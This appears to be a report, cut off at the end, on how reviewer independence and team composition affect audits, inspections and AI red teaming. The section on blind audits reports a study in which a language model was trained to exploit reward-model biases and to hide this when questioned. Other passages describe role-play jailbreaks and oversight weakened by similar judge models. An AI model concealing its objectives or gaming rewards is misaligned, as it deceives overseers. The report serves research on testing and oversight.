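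A key assumptions check helps a team re-examine premises that its members have forgotten, never connected with one another or not reviewed since circumstances changed. When everyone shares a premise, the check tends to formalise what the team already thinks. It can do harm if a manager takes the finished table as proof that the team has considered everything.

A colleague who plays devil's advocate is probably better than no critic, but she can attack only the assumptions she notices. The post-1973 proposal for a senior insider would have had this weakness, which is why Shryock wanted someone with a different perspective. A devil's advocate would be more useful if she chose an assumption she really doubts.

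Dividing a project team into Team A and Team B helps least when the members all agree, because both halves have the same blind spots. It is more promising when the members already disagree about the launch and the manager divides them by opinion. Genuine disagreement also helped the groups in the pilot-selection experiment.

If the developer has an outsider for only an hour, the engineers should hold their premortem and assumptions check first. The visitor from the housing charity should then write her own list before reading theirs, so that their list does not narrow her thinking. The group can spend the rest of the hour on the items that appear only on her list.

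## Audits, inspections and software faults: evidence from other fields

Audits and inspections often leave a record of who did the review, who paid for it and how many faults the reviewer reported. Economists and management researchers have used these records to study reviewers whose work has real consequences, which laboratory tasks seldom have. The records rarely show whether a reviewer missed a fault or noticed it and kept quiet. Participants in software experiments had little reason to hide faults, so the faults they didn't report are more likely to be ones they missed.

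### Who pays the reviewer

The best evidence about pay comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator on 473 industrial plants that had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant normally chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000 to carry out. Some auditors apparently saved money by skipping some measurements.

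For about half of the plants, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate high enough to cover the work.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, on unannounced visits.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat readings.

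In the other plants, 93% of the auditors' readings for particles in boiler smoke were within the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform reduced these false reports by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants in the reformed system, so the improvement was not due only to better auditors joining it. The plants in the reformed system also reduced their emissions.

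All these auditors were outsiders who had taken no part in running the plants, so they already had technical independence. The reform added financial independence, and also some managerial independence because a plant could no longer choose or dismiss its auditor. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from pay and how much from the threat of a repeat visit.

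The auditors failed mainly in their reporting. In the unreformed system, 73% of their particle readings fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Honest mistakes would not cluster like this just below the limit. But an auditor who made up a reading without taking a sample could not have known how bad the pollution was.

Factory audits show a smaller effect of pay. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits that one large auditing company conducted at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The audits checked whether suppliers were following rules on matters such as child labour, wages and fire safety, and found an average of 6.5 violations. The researchers compared audits of the same factory and allowed for differences such as audit team size and the number of previous audits.

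| Feature of the audit | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The best-trained member had taken one more training course | 2% more |
| The team was all female, instead of all male | 6% more |
| The team included men and women, instead of only men | 7% more |

The 8% difference may understate the problem. Nobody repeated these audits, so there is no record of the violations that auditors left out even when the buyer paid. Researchers in the Gujarat trial could detect false reports because they had a second set of measurements.

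For the tenants' chatbot, both studies suggest that hiring an outside firm may achieve little if the head of the launch selects the firm, pays it from her own budget and decides whether to rehire it. A reviewer from another department might be more candid if someone other than the head of the launch controls the reviewer's pay and next assignment.

### Reviewers who come back

Familiarity most resembles a loss of technical independence, though it does not fit exactly into any of the three kinds. This is because a returning auditor starts with her earlier understanding of the factory, which she formed partly by listening to its managers.

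The 4% difference in the factory audits is about 0.3 of a violation per audit. Factories tend to improve after an audit, so returning auditors might report fewer violations because there are fewer to find. Short and colleagues allowed for this and still found that returning auditors reported fewer violations. The company said it assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, so it probably did not send them back to the better factories on purpose. The researchers could not tell why returning auditors reported less. The auditors may have concentrated on the problems they found last time and missed new ones, or become too friendly with the managers to report everything.

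*Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) used a different measure of quality, product recalls, to study US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspections of medical device plants. Ball told Today's Medical Developments that a fall in violations may mean only that a plant has improved, whereas recalls of faulty products are hard to manipulate. The data covered 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls over seven years, according to INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017).

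Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?* reports that the risk of a recall rose by 21% when the same investigator inspected a plant a second time and by 57% after a third inspection. Ball explained in Outsourcing-Pharma's *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017) that the results of a first visit predicted recalls well, but those of repeat visits were much less predictive.

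The figure for third visits depends on few cases, as the counts in the online appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* imply that only 285 of the 4,767 inspections were an investigator's third or later visit to a plant. The researchers' estimate that rotating investigators would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20%, is a projection from past records. The FDA had not assigned investigators at random for the study, so plants that the same investigator visited repeatedly may have differed in other ways.

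Ball suspected that returning inspectors became complacent and either missed faults or did not look for them. Siemsen suggested that managers who know their inspector may relax the plant's standards, in which case the plant would have more faults even if the inspector were as observant as before. Similarly, if a chatbot's engineers know that a certain red-team reviewer always asks about the safety filter, they may prepare the filter carefully and neglect everything else.

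A rotation rule does not guarantee honest reports. Before the trial, Gujarat already barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, yet false reports were common. A new auditor who is also paid by the plant has much the same reason to please it.

Rotation also has a drawback. Several managers of auditing firms told Short and colleagues that auditors who knew a factory and its staff could work faster. If the housing charity's visitor joined every review of the chatbot, she would need less briefing each time but might gradually stop finding the English-only tests odd. The developer could replace her after two or three reviews, but would then have to brief someone new.

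### Training and gender on the audit team

The factory audit study gives good evidence that having a woman on the team was associated with more reported violations, but little evidence that mixing men and women itself mattered. Compared with all-male teams, mixed teams reported 7% more violations and all-female teams reported 6% more. The difference between mixed and all-female teams could easily be due to chance.

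One explanation, offered by auditors the researchers interviewed, is that workers in the audited factories, most of whom were women, spoke more openly to female auditors. The auditors also said that some male managers found it harder to open up to women. If so, an all-male team could miss a violation because nobody told them about it. Female auditors may also have been more willing to report what they found, and the violation counts cannot separate these two explanations. On the chatbot's red team, a Portuguese speaker might likewise learn more from Portuguese-speaking tenants than an equally observant colleague who needed an interpreter.

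A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the company's courses also reported about one more violation per audit than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. That is roughly three times the difference associated with a returning auditor. If both differences are causal, a manager who replaces a trained reviewer with an untrained newcomer could lose more than she gains. Graduate degrees made no measurable difference, perhaps because the courses taught specific skills such as spotting a falsified payroll.

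### Reviewers who think like the authors

Reviewers for scientific journals are often connected to the authors whose papers they review. Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review*, studied 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to the journal PLOS ONE. They measured how close reviewers were to authors by counting steps in the network of co-authors. A reviewer who had written a paper with one of the authors was one step away, a co-author of a co-author was two, and everyone else counted as three.

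The researchers scored reviewers' recommendations as 1 for rejection, 2 for major revision, 3 for minor revision and 4 for acceptance. Among first-round reviewers of the same manuscript, each step closer to the authors added about 0.11 points. In a statistical model, the probability of recommending rejection was 7.1% for the authors' former co-authors and 20.4% for the most distant reviewers.

Teplitskiy and colleagues thought that favouritism, such as a reviewer deciding not to mention a flaw in a friend's experiment, was the obvious explanation but could not account for the whole pattern. Reviewers two steps away were also more generous than those further off, by about 0.09 points, although neither group had much to gain. PLOS ONE also accepted about 70% of submissions and had no limit on space, so authors were not competing for a few places.

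The researchers proposed instead that people who are close in the network tend to belong to the same school of thought and share views about which methods to trust, so a reviewer may not see a questionable method as a flaw. If so, the study is an example of people sharing a blind spot without working on the same project. The evidence is indirect because nobody asked the reviewers what they had noticed, and reviewers may also extend some goodwill to friends of friends.

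The study also cannot show which reviewers were right. Close reviewers may have been too lenient, or distant ones may have rejected sound work because they did not understand it. Reviewers of the same manuscript agreed only slightly more than expected by chance (0.19 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), even though the journal had told them to judge scientific validity and ignore importance. Similarly, if a mixed red team raises more objections, some of them may come from misunderstanding.

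If schools of thought are the main cause, excluding the authors' friends will not solve the problem. Teplitskiy and colleagues recommend recruiting reviewers from different professional networks. An engineer at another firm who has never met the chatbot's launch team but tests chatbots in the same way may be less of an outsider than she seems.

### Separate people who make the same mistakes

The peer reviewers may have had personal reasons to be lenient, but the programmers in Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986) had none. The study tested whether programs written independently also fail independently, using 27 versions of a program written from the same specification. Jack Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded software, reports that each version went through a million automated tests and that many failed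 in the same way on the same input.

Knight and Leveson found more shared failures than coincidence could plausibly explain, and they rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level. They limited this conclusion to the problem the programmers had worked on. Their result agrees with the models of shared blind spots.

Supporters of multi-version programming objected to the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed what the two had done and written. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later studied why the failures coincided and concluded that minor differences in the programmers' working environment would probably do little to prevent shared faults.

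Knight and Leveson's experiment shows that separating programmers did not make their mistakes independent. It does not show that separation is useless, because they did not compare these programmers with others who worked together. The programmers were also writing software, whereas a red team looks for faults in somebody else's work. Still, the result is a reason for a manager who has two engineers review the chatbot in separate rooms not to treat their agreement as strong confirmation. Both may have failed to think of Portuguese, even if neither influenced the other.

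This problem is current again because language models have greatly reduced the cost of writing a program. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started to generate many versions from one specification. A developer who used several copies of one model as red team members would also have to ask whether the copies miss the same things.

### People who do not know the subject

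Outsiders' ignorance is usually a disadvantage, but it may also help them question what experts take for granted. In *The Impact of Domain Knowledge on the Effectiveness of Requirements Idea Generation*, Berry describes this dilemma for people who decide what new software should do. Knowing the domain, or the subject the software deals with, makes the problem easier to understand, but it can also lead people to accept the domain's tacit assumptions.

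In controlled experiments, Niknafs and Berry had teams of students generate ideas for what a piece of software should do. The teams differed in how many members knew the software's domain. They concluded that a team was more effective when it included someone who did not know the domain but had a background in computer science or software engineering.

Of the studies in this group, *The Impact of Domain Knowledge on the Effectiveness of Requirements Engineering Activities* (Niknafs, 2014) used the task most like looking for unstated assumptions, because its teams had no list of rules to check. It is also among the weakest statistically. Niknafs called the experimental results "not conclusive", although a case study agreed with them. Some mixes of members were also represented by fewer teams than others, which made real differences harder to detect. Educational background had a significant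 effect of its own, so the helpful newcomers may have contributed through their training as well as their fresh view.

The experiments varied what members knew, which is part of technical independence, but did not vary pay or reporting lines. A team may have failed to produce an idea because nobody thought of it or because somebody kept it to herself. Berry's explanation concerns the first possibility, since a person who takes an assumption for granted has nothing to report.

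In the chatbot example, the helpful newcomer is more like a software engineer from another project who has never dealt with a landlord dispute. He might ask why the chatbot assumes that a tenant has a written contract. The finding does not favour the visitor from the housing charity, because she knows the chatbot's domain, tenants and housing law, but not software. She may well be useful too, but by contributing facts about tenants that the engineers lack.

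### Two people, two lists

In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four usability specialists separately watch the same four video recordings of people using a system and list the places where those people had trouble. The specialists found 93 problems in total. Only 20% of these were on all four lists, and 46% were on just one.

Hertzum and Jacobsen's 2001 review, *The evaluator effect*, covered eleven studies of three common evaluation methods and found similar disagreement among evaluators with all three. Experienced evaluators still disagreed, and evaluators missed severe problems as well as cosmetic ones. Some of the disagreement depends on how researchers decide whether two differently worded entries describe the same problem.

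These evaluators' results are compatible with those of Knight and Leveson, whose programmers made the same mistakes more often than independent errors would produce, although the two seem to conflict. Each of the four evaluators found about half of the 93 problems, according to Userfocus' *If I mentioned the ‘observer effect’ in usability testing*. If each had found any given problem with probability one half, independently of the others, then of the problems found by at least one evaluator, 1 in 15 (about 7%) would have been found by all four and 4 in 15 (about 27%) by exactly one. The actual figures were higher, at 20% and 46%. The likely reason is that some problems were obvious to everyone, while others were so hard to spot that only one evaluator happened to notice them. All four probably missed other hard problems.

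The studies did not vary the evaluators' independence from the product's developers. The evaluators had little reason to withhold problems, so most omissions probably occurred because an evaluator did not notice a problem or did not consider it one. If two people with the same training and the same recordings produce such different lists, a single same-project red team and a single mixed one will also produce different lists, regardless of who employs their members. A developer would need many teams of each kind to see whether composition made a difference. The overlap between lists can also be used in capture-recapture estimates of how many faults remain unfound.

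### From checking rules to questioning them

Most auditors compare what they see with a rule someone else wrote. In Gujarat, the limit for particles in smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and the auditors had to measure the smoke, whatever they thought of the limit. The factory auditors filled in a yes-or-no checklist, with items such as whether a fire exit was blocked. Short and colleagues also left out subjects such as the right to organise, because auditors interpreted those rules differently from country to country. An auditor who thought the rules overlooked a serious danger could not have changed the violation count by saying so.

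Some of an AI red team's work is of this kind. An auditor could check the launch team's results by rerunning a random sample of its 2,000 hostile prompts. The Gujarat evidence applies quite directly, because a false test result resembles a false pollution reading and a second measurement can expose it. But the auditor could confirm every result without questioning why all the prompts were in English.

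Pay might have a larger effect on dissent about assumptions than on test results. The engineering colleges could expose a false reading by taking another sample, but nobody can prove that a reviewer thought of Portuguese-speaking tenants and decided not to mention them. A reviewer who wants to be hired again therefore risks less by keeping quiet than an auditor does by reporting a false reading. On the other hand, an audit report could lead the regulator to shut down a plant. A doubt about an assumption seldom has such serious consequences, so the head of the launch may put less pressure on the reviewer than a plant owner puts on an auditor. None of these studies measured which effect is stronger.

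The evidence on familiarity depends less on written rules. A company may have to recall a device because of a defect the inspection rules did not anticipate, and a peer reviewer judging validity can reject the premise of an experiment. Repeat inspections were associated with more recalls, and reviewers closer to the authors were more lenient. These results give some reason to expect that familiarity also makes people less likely to question a project's assumptions, although neither study counted such challenges.

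None of the four field studies included reviewers who worked for the organisation under review. An engineer who has spent a year on the chatbot has much closer ties to it than an FDA investigator has to a plant on a third visit, so she might be expected to challenge it less. She also knows far more about the chatbot than the investigator knows about the plant, and could find faults that no visitor would. Comparing outsiders with weaker and stronger ties cannot show whether her closer ties or her greater knowledge would matter more.

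## Studies of who tests AI models and what they find

Searches of the main preprint server for AI research found no experiment that compares a same-project team with a mixed team on an AI system, though one could have been published elsewhere or run internally at a company. The closest studies compare testers with different backgrounds or auditors with different access to a model, and most count successful attacks rather than doubtful assumptions.

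The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that a red team's composition can significantly influence its results, including the range of risks it covers. That influence could improve or worsen the results. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that internal red teams have a "familiarity blind spot" because most of their members are adult technical professionals who test for failures they can imagine from their own position. By this reasoning, a team of adult engineers from another company would have the same blind spot, so the argument better supports recruiting people of different ages and professions than recruiting outsiders.

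### Crowdworkers and the developer's own staff

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues released 38,961 attacks on language models built by their employer, Anthropic. The testers were 324 crowdworkers in the United States, nearly all from the online marketplace Mechanical Turk. Each held short conversations with an AI assistant, tried to get it to say something harmful, and rated their own success. The instructions suggested some topics but otherwise let the testers choose their attacks.

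None of the crowdworkers in the study by Ganguli and colleagues had built the models they attacked. The group was less varied than its size suggests, because about 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Of the 115 who answered a survey about themselves, 82% were white and 64% had a college degree. The researchers collected the attacks anonymously, so they couldn't check whether people with different backgrounds attacked the models differently.

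How the developer paid testers also affected what they tried. Mechanical Turk workers earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, so they earned more by working faster. Some reused a template that asked for an insulting word for a group, changing the group and the word's first letter each time. A longer list from such a tester is weak evidence that she has found more distinct faults.

Anthropic's staff also tested the models informally and found successful types of attack that were missing from the crowdworkers' data. One was to ask the assistant to play a malevolent character, which exploited its training to be helpful. The crowdworkers also never asked for harmful computer code, although the models had been trained on some code. Ganguli and colleagues thought that experts might have tried this, or that the instructions could have mentioned it.

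This is a rare case in which staff and outside crowdworkers tested the same models, and the staff found something that hundreds of crowdworkers had missed. The staff may have thought of role-play because they knew how the models had learned to be helpful, but they may also have been able to take more time. The crowdworkers surprised the researchers too, for example with subtle attempts to obtain misinformation and a small group of attacks about animal abuse. The paper has no matching record of the staff's attempts, so nobody can count what each group missed.

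People also disagreed about which attacks had worked. Three reviewers read 1,000 of the conversations and rated them on the same five-point scale the testers had used. Agreement among the four raters of each conversation was 0.32 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. Comparing two red teams could therefore give different results depending on who judges their findings.

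### Experts, crowds and conflicts of interest

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* examined six exercises that had become public by early 2024. They covered Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and a public event at the DEF CON hacking conference. Feffer and his co-authors found three types of team: hand-picked subject experts, crowds, and language models.

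These types don't correspond to same-project and mixed teams, because the experts came from both inside and outside the developer. Crowd members spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, whereas red teaming in two of the exercises reportedly continued for six or seven months before release. Crowds tended to concentrate on risks for which they could quickly produce a harmful answer. Experts explored different risks in more detail, but it's unclear how much of this was due to their expertise and how much to the extra time.

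The paper warns that internal teams may never recommend a drastic step, such as blocking a model's release, because of conflicts of interest. External teams may be more willing to recommend it but often lack the power to carry it out. The paper suggests a hybrid of the two, provided that someone holds the developer accountable for disclosing the team's recommendations.

Their warning is about what a team recommends, which comes after noticing a fault. An engineer on the tenants' chatbot might write down every doubt about English and still not propose a delay. The six cases give little evidence of how often this happens. Every exercise found problems and none led a developer to withhold its model, but the researchers had to rely on what developers chose to publish, and only half of the exercises led to published examples of specific harmful behaviour.

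Support for external red teams is nevertheless strong among experts on advanced AI. In a survey by Schuett and colleagues, which the paper cites, 98% of respondents from AI laboratories, universities and civil society agreed at least somewhat that developers should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models. The survey measured opinion, and respondents were not choosing between an external team and a mixed one.

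### Matching testers and raters to the people at risk

Google researchers tested one kind of group membership more directly in *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024). In January 2024, they collected 8,360 conversations in which 225 testers tried to make a chatbot break a rule. Computer-generated instructions for each conversation specified the rule to attack, how aggressive to be, what sort of user to imitate and, for rules on hate speech and stereotypes, which demographic group to target. The testers could choose their own topic.

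The researchers planned to have members of a demographic group carry out half of the attacks on that group and other people carry out the rest. They also had people from inside and outside the group rate whether the chatbot had broken the rule.

| Outcome | Member of the targeted group | Someone else | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester made the chatbot break any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |
| Tester made it break the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
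| Rater judged that it had broken the hate speech rule | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Rater judged that it had broken the stereotypes rule | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Rater judged that it had broken either rule | 45% | 39% | 0.01 |

Group membership made no clear difference to whether attacks succeeded, although one comparison showed a six-point gap, which is too large to dismiss. Membership did affect what raters counted as a fault. For both rules together, the paper's tables give 38% or 39% for raters outside the group, but its main text gives 30%, which would make the effect much larger.

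Raters from the targeted group were more likely to object to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Other raters were more likely to object when the chatbot failed to contradict a user's offensive remark. However, most conversations went to only one kind of rater, so the two sets of raters were partly judging different material.

The results suggest that a red-team member's background may matter more when reading the chatbot's answers than when writing the attacks. For example, an English-speaking engineer can translate a hostile prompt into Portuguese but may not see that the reply is insulting to a Brazilian tenant. However, the study compared people by demographic group, not by whether they had built the chatbot, and all the testers and raters lived in the United States and worked in English.

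Weidinger and colleagues also compared the topics that different red teams had covered. They took up to 4,000 conversations from each of four sources: their own testers, Anthropic's crowdworkers, the DEF CON event, and ordinary users who had reported that a chatbot behaved badly. They then sorted the conversations into 20 topic clusters. About 30% of the users' reports were in a cluster about advice and recommendations, which contained fewer than 1% of the red teams' conversations. Another 13% concerned software or image analysis, compared with 12 of the red teams' 11,626 conversations.

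Part of this gap comes from the tasks. The Google testers could not upload documents, and the red teams were looking for harmful answers, whereas a user may report one that is merely useless. But the three red teams, though organised separately, may also have shared the assumption that a chatbot's important failures are those a hostile user provokes. All three consisted largely or entirely of people who had not built the models they attacked, so being outsiders did not lead them to the problems users had.

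### What the testers are told, and whom they work with

A red team's instructions can change its results even if its members stay the same. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) started with five sets of instructions from real exercises, including the one for Anthropic's crowdworkers. They rewrote each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. One language model then used all 45 to attack five other models, making 22,500 attacks in total.

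Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named a broad kind of harm or a very specific one than when they named something in between. Success was also more common when the instructions included examples and less common when they defined the harm. The researchers saw the same patterns when they repeated the test with a more advanced model.

The experiment varied the brief and kept the tester the same, while a study of group composition needs to do the reverse. It shows that if the head of the chatbot launch gave her own engineers a one-line request and the visitors a five-page guide, any difference between the two teams' results might come from the guide. Human testers may react less strongly to wording than a language model does, and a higher success rate does not mean that a team has questioned more of the project's premises. Still, Feffer and colleagues point out that instructions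 limit in advance which harms an exercise can reveal, and this applies to human testers too. If the brief for the chatbot says "test the English version", even a Portuguese-speaking outsider may not raise her doubts.

Professional variety also seems uncommon. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) draws on interviews with 22 people who work on red teaming. None reported doing this work with experts from outside computer science, although participants said that law, language and culture affect whether an answer is harmful. One had thought of mixing several languages within a sentence, which can defeat a model that is safe in each language separately. A computer scientist can therefore find a fault in language handling without outside help, but whether the product's users will speak the language it was designed for is a further question.

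### A blind audit with a known answer

In most red-teaming exercises, nobody knows how many faults there are to find. A 2025 experiment at Anthropic avoided this problem by using a seeded flaw, one the experimenters had planted. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective its developers would not want, then asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what was wrong.

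The hidden objective concerned reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training. The experimenters wrote fictional documents claiming that reward models have 52 odd preferences, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They trained the language model to exploit 47 of these preferences, and it began to exploit the other five as well. This suggested that it had learned a general tendency to exploit any reward-model preference it had information about. They also trained it not to reveal this tendency when questioned.

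Three teams could examine the model itself and a sample of its training data, and all three discovered the objective. The fourth could only question the model and failed to discover the objective. The successful teams all found the small part of the training data that described the reward models' supposed preferences. The fastest used a sophisticated tool for examining the model's internal workings, but the researchers later concluded that a simple search of the data by meaning could have led to the same solution.

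The fourth team likely did worse because it could not see the data. Had it come from another company, its result could have been mistaken for evidence that outsiders are worse auditors. The experiment does not isolate the effect of access, though, because only one team had limited access and the teams also differed in size and background. Marks and colleagues say that these differences prevent confident conclusions about which auditing techniques work best. They must also prevent confident conclusions about how a team's membership affects its results.

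Access also affects whether testers can question assumptions. A visitor who can only chat with the tenants' chatbot may find that it answers badly in Portuguese, but she has no way to learn that all 2,000 test prompts were in English. She might report the fault without realising that the launch team's evidence of safety doesn't cover Portuguese.

The audit was realistic in that developers can easily assume a model that appears to behave well does so for the right reason. But it was artificially easy because a small part of the training data stated the planted preferences explicitly, whereas a real project's unstated premises may not be in any document. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) have since released a copy of such a model with its data in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Other researchers could use it to compare teams that differ in composition but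 have the same access, if they can find auditors who have not read about the planted preferences.

### When the testers are language models

Many AI red teams now use models instead of people. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming works in 2026 and found that 190 used automated methods. A developer can have one language model write thousands of hostile prompts and another mark the answers. Choosing the members of a red team then partly means choosing which models to use.

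*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) accepts that automated attackers find more vulnerabilities than people do on several benchmarks, and find them faster and more cheaply. But a benchmark covers only the harms and settings chosen beforehand. The paper compares this with medicine, where trials that excluded women could be rigorous and still leave out half the eventual patients. An automated tester of an English-only chatbot could likewise search every kind of hostile English prompt efficiently and still test nothing in other languages.

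An AI tester from the same model family as the chatbot it tests may miss the chatbot's faults, much as an engineer may miss the faults of a colleague with the same training. One developer makes the models in a family, using similar data and methods. If the chatbot's model has learned a false rule about eviction notices, the tester may have learned it too and would then mark the wrong answer as correct.

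Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of how far two models make the same mistakes. They called it Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), and for multiple-choice questions it is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the probability that the two models choose the same option, averaged over all questions. The term c_exp is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracy, if each spread its mistakes evenly over the wrong options. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than such a pair would, and 1 means complete agreement.

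Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and always put all their confidence in one option. By chance, they would both be right 64% of the time and choose the same wrong option about 1.3% of the time, so their expected agreement, c_exp, is about 0.653. Now suppose they are right on the same 80% of questions, give the same wrong answer on another 10%, and give different wrong answers on the last 10%. They agree on 90% of questions, so CAPA is (0.9 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.71. An older measure, error consistency, would give 1 because it records only whether each model was right or wrong. CAPA counts the different wrong answers as disagreement, which is useful to a red team because disagreements signal which questions somebody should look at.

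The researchers then had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether other models' written answers were correct. Judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. This is partly because good models tend to resemble good judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations for individual judges were lower, between 0.35 and 0.65, but still statistically significant.

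In one example, a large Qwen model acting as a judge graded 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% for a larger Llama model. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%, so a developer who relied on the judge would have picked the wrong model.

Choosing a tester from another company may not be enough to avoid shared mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared each with models in the same group from other developers, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty probably doesn't explain this trend. Errors can coincide just because some questions are hard for everyone, as the Eckhardt and Lee model shows, but similarity was only slightly greater on harder questions. The evidence comes from multiple-choice tests of models that are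 now old, and it does not show what caused the similarity.

### Different models or more attempts

*HoF-Bench* (2026) gave ten more recent models a task closer to red teaming, which was to find 95 known security flaws in real software. One attempt by each of the four leading models would be expected to find 68 flaws in total, while four attempts by the best model found 65. The mixed group did slightly better even though three of its four models were weaker than the best one. This fits the idea behind Hong and Page's theorem that a less able searcher can help if it gets stuck in different places.

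However, the advantage of variety was small, at three flaws out of 95. Giving a model four attempts instead of one had a larger effect and found about 12 to 20 more flaws. A developer who added a second company's model to an existing red team might therefore attribute an improvement to its different perspective when another run of the first model would have produced the same improvement.

Using a variety of models also saved money. Twelve attempts spread over three cheap models found 70 flaws for $66, while four attempts by the best model cost $128. Because this comparison changes both the number of attempts and the mix of models, it is better evidence about cost than about whether different models miss different flaws.

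Given information about the context and four attempts each, the ten models together found 84 of the 95 flaws. Including their attempts without that information raises the total to 85. AI systems had originally discovered all 95 flaws, so the test left out any that only a person would notice. It may therefore underestimate what a red team loses by relying entirely on models.

### How far a model resembles a colleague

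The comparison between a related model and a project colleague is mainly about technical independence, and it is weaker for knowledge of the project. An engineer who has sat through a year of meetings may remember why the launch team chose English, but a model has only the information someone gives it. In this respect, even a model from the chatbot's own family is like a newcomer and might question a decision the engineers have stopped noticing. It might also miss the Portuguese messages in the trial logs because nobody included the logs in its instructions.

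An AI model used as a tester has no salary or friendships to protect, so the usual social reasons for silence do not apply, but its output can still be incomplete. Feffer and colleagues found that instructions for AI testers often say that the model is exempt from ethical constraints, presumably because a model trained to be safe may otherwise refuse to write an attack. Whoever runs the test chooses the model, writes its instructions and decides which results to keep. If that person is the head of the launch, using another company's model does not make the review independent of the launch's management.

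Copies of a model differ from one another less than colleagues do, because they share the same training and their answers vary mainly through random choices during text generation. Three engineers on the same project may have grown up in different countries, rented from different landlords and learned different languages. But a single model was trained on more languages and more accounts of housing disputes than any engineer has learned from, so it may fail less because it lacks relevant knowledge than because it doesn't use it when the instructions mention only English-speaking users.

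### Personas and lists of people affected

*PersonaTeaming* (2025) tested automated red teaming in which a model takes on a persona, an invented person with a particular background. With personas such as a political strategist and a stay-at-home mother, some attacks were more creative and better targeted. Personas of ordinary users, used alone, produced more varied prompts but less successful attacks than the method without personas.

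A red team that wanted only successful attacks might reject these personas, while one looking for neglected users might value their variety. The researchers caution that personas fall far short of capturing real people's expertise and experience, and can be fairly stereotypical. A model playing a Brazilian tenant might write in Portuguese but leave out what troubles actual tenants most.

The method could also generate personas that fit its starting prompts. If all those prompts came from the chatbot's launch team, the personas might be English-speaking tenants with different jobs, and someone may still have to ask for a tenant who speaks another language. A persona resembles assigned dissent in that the model presents a point of view because someone requested it. The laboratory objection to devil's advocates is that listeners discount an insincere critic. This matters less here because the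 team can run the prompt and see whether the chatbot fails.

AI can also help people think of objections themselves. *Farsight* (2024) describes a tool that suggests possible uses of an AI application, the people it might affect and the harms it might do them. In an experiment, people building prototypes anticipated significantly more harms with the tool than with existing resources, and the harms they listed were of about the same quality. Many could quickly name a harm once the tool had suggested who might suffer it. For example, when the tool listed teachers among the people affected by an AI mathematics tutor, one participant realised that teachers might struggle to fit the tutor into their lessons.

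Of the tasks in these studies, this one comes closest to bringing out a dissenting assumption. A chatbot engineer who sees "tenants with limited English" on a list may doubt the test set, even though nobody from outside the project has joined the team. The tool prompted the participants, who based their objections on what they already knew. *Farsight* compared the tool with other resources rather than with human visitors, so it does not show whether someone from the housing charity would have raised harms that the tool and the engineers both missed.

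## How red teams work inside AI developers, and who may speak to whom

A tester at an AI company who doubts an assumption also has to deal with a manager, a deadline and rules about whom she may talk to. Most studies of AI testers leave these constraints out. They became the subject of a public dispute in autumn 2026, after OpenAI promised to let outside assessors work inside the company and critics complained that the assessors could freely question too few of its staff.

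### Where developers place their red teams

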